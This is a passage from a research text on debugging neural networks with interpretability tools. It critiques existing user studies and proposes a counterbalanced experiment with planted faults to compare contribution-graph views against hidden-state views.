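Some comments from users of larger systems support this. Three of the four iNNspector participants thought people would need training to use all its functions. In the bird study, some participants felt overwhelmed at first, and several wanted the tool to narrow their options and suggest steps for each kind of failure. But these comments show only that a large tool can be hard to learn. A narrower tool might be faster to use but still lead people to the wrong cause if it leaves out the faulty part.

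None of these studies has people do the same task with a narrow tool and a broad one, so the reply is plausible but untested. The closest is the comparison of *DeepSeer* with LIME. *DeepSeer* did better, but the answer key favored it because the key was based partly on hidden states.

### A fair comparison of selective and hidden-state views

A fair test would need planted faults, the same people and models for both views, and some faults that the selective view does not show. None of these studies meets all of these conditions. Balayn and colleagues planted faults but gave everyone the same tool. Felder and colleagues gave the same people several displays, but compared summaries with text.

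The researchers would need to know where each fault is and what caused it. Those who ran the bird study knew that the cactus had misled the model but not which neurons had learned to recognize it. To create a fault in a known location, researchers could edit one component directly, for example by making a feed-forward block lower the score of a certain name, and check that undoing the edit restores the correct output. Faults that arise during training may be spread over many components and harder to find, so the test should also include some of these and score participants on whether they identify the cause.

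For a language model, the selective view could be a contribution graph. The hidden-state view could decode the states at every layer and summarize how active each layer is. The test could then include faults such as these:

| Planted fault | Contribution graph | Hidden-state view |
|---|---|---|
| An attention head copies the wrong name | Shows the head | Shows where the wrong name takes the lead, but not which head caused it |
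| A feed-forward block suppresses the right answer | May omit the block | Shows where the right answer falls behind |
| Most neurons in one layer are switched off | Hard to notice from one prediction | Shows a mostly inactive layer |
| The beam is too narrow | Does not show it | Does not show it |

The last fault tests whether people blame a component just because it is on the screen. A few models with no planted fault would also test this, and participants should be able to answer that they found nothing.

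Participants would probably remember the answer to a fault they had already diagnosed, so the researchers would need two sets of similar faults. Each participant would debug one set with the selective view and the other with the hidden-state view. Half would start with the selective view, and within each half the researchers would also vary which set went with which view. Otherwise, practice or an easier set could make one view look better. Participants would also debug a third set with only the outputs and a notebook, to show whether either view is worth using.

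Participants should get equal training and the same time limit for both views. Before anyone starts, the researchers should write the answer key from their record of the planted faults. They should measure how many faults participants find, how long they take and how many false diagnoses they make. The researchers should also test each proposed repair on new inputs.

The results for faults inside and outside the selective view should be separate, because the overall winner depends on the mix. Suppose that people using the selective view find 80% of the faults it shows and 20% of those it does not, while people using the hidden-state view find 55% of both. If a quarter of the faults are outside the selective view, its users find 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65% overall and do better. If half are outside, they find only 50% and do worse. The two views are equal when the share of outside faults,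 *p*, satisfies

$$0.8(1 - p) + 0.2p = 0.55$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.42. A development team could estimate its own share from a record of past repairs, by checking how many of the faults would have been visible in the selective view.
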